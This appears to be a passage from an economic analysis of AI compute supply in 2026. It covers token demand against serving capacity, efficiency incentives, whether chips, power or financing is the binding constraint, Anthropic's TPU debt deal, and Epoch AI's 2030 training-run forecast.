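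Labs also absorb some of the price cuts. According to its filing, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Competition is therefore reducing the prices labs can charge at the same time as the shortage makes short-term computing more expensive.

Demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI estimated in May that capacity for a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. It also estimated that the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short prompts but only 500 million for very long ones. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At these growth rates, demand at the high end of that range would exceed capacity for short prompts after about a year and a half (ln(20 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(10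 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1.5), and demand at the low end would do so after more than four years. For very long prompts, demand at the high end was already eight times capacity. Agents send long prompts, which helps explain why rents have risen even though there was plenty of capacity for ordinary chat.

### Efficiency under scarcity

A shortage gives labs a stronger reason to use computing efficiently. A lab that needs fewer chips for a task normally saves the rent on them, but during a shortage it can use the freed chips to serve customers it would otherwise have turned away. Anthropic uses less than 18 cents of computing for each dollar of revenue, so each dollar's worth of freed computing could bring in more than $5. Epoch AI therefore expects labs to put more effort into serving models efficiently.

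There is little evidence that scarcity has made algorithms improve faster. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model with a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That trend began well before chip rental prices rose in 2026, so labs evidently have strong reasons to save computing power even without a shortage.

DeepSeek offers a better case for the effect of scarcity. In 2024, when export controls already limited its access to chips, it introduced multi-head latent attention, a method that stores a compressed version of the text so far. The method needs roughly four times as much arithmetic for that part of the model but far less memory bandwidth, which helps when bandwidth is the scarcer of the two. Moonshot, another Chinese company, uses it in Kimi K2.6. But memory bandwidth limits inference everywhere, so a lab with unlimited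 access to chips would also have had good reason to invent the method.

Scarcity can also slow this kind of research, because researchers must test new methods on real models. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of its models. A lab that moves chips from research to serving customers runs fewer experiments. The shortage most likely speeds up progress on serving models cheaply and slows progress on ideas that need large tests, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

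### Chips, power or money

Chip sales and memory prices suggest that chips are still the main limit, though several groups argue that they no longer are. If data centres were the tightest limit, unsold chips would pile up and memory would get cheaper. Instead, Nvidia sells all it can make and memory prices are still rising. Chip rental prices don't show which limit is tightest, because they would rise whether chips, buildings or electricity were scarce.

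Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) concludes that the constraint has moved to power, land, permits and debt. Of the GPUs it tracked in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, 100,000 were in operation by July, 309,000 were being installed and 1.66 million had been announced, so less than 5% of the total was running.

The 5% figure is weak evidence for that. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these GPUs by the end of 2025, more than eight times the number the index counts as running or being installed. The index therefore misses most existing chips, while its total includes projects that may take years and whose chips Nvidia has not made yet.

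Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre implies an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total annual cost. Doubling the price of power would raise that total by only 7%, so a company without a grid connection can afford expensive generators. Builders have kept pace so far. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the growth in new chips, although it describes only the most ambitious sites. An unfinished building can still delay delivery to a particular customer, so Nvidia checks that sites are ready before it ships.

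The evidence on finance is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion that investors lent for Anthropic's TPUs and data centres. The project began when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this debt, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5%.

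On a five-year loan repaid in equal instalments, the higher rate raises the annual payment by about 8%. Lenders who doubt Anthropic therefore make its computing somewhat more expensive but do not stop it from getting chips. This applies to a lab with very fast revenue growth and a supplier willing to share the risk. The debt without Broadcom's support was only 13% of the total, and nobody knows how much more investors would have lent without that support.

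An article in The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck. At up to $50 billion per gigawatt, meeting McKinsey's projection of demand in 2030 could cost almost $7 trillion, according to the article. It introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies need to borrow heavily, so they reach their credit limits sooner than hyperscalers do. The hyperscalers are getting closer to their limits too. In June, Epoch AI expected their capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

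Chips therefore look like the tightest limit in 2026 and 2027, while power and finance determine which customers can use them. From 2028, finance is the most likely to become the tightest limit, because new factories will allow higher output, which will need more funding. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers' capital spending will be $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

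### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI forecast that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the tightest limit, while chip production would allow a run more than four times as large. So far chips have been scarcer than power. The forecast could still prove right, because it concerned only the largest single training run in 2030. The present shortage also comes from inference, and chip production may catch up by then.

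The forecast training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030 still looks attainable. Grok 4, from mid-2025, had the largest run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though developers publish too little to rule out larger ones. Reaching the forecast size would take a 400-fold increase in five and a half years, or about threefold growth a year, compared with about fivefold a year since 2020. If labs can no longer expand their computing power faster than the world's supply grows, and training runs grow only 2.5-fold a year after Grok 4, the largest run in 2030 would be about 8 × 10²⁸ operations. Developers would then reach the forecast size about a year late.
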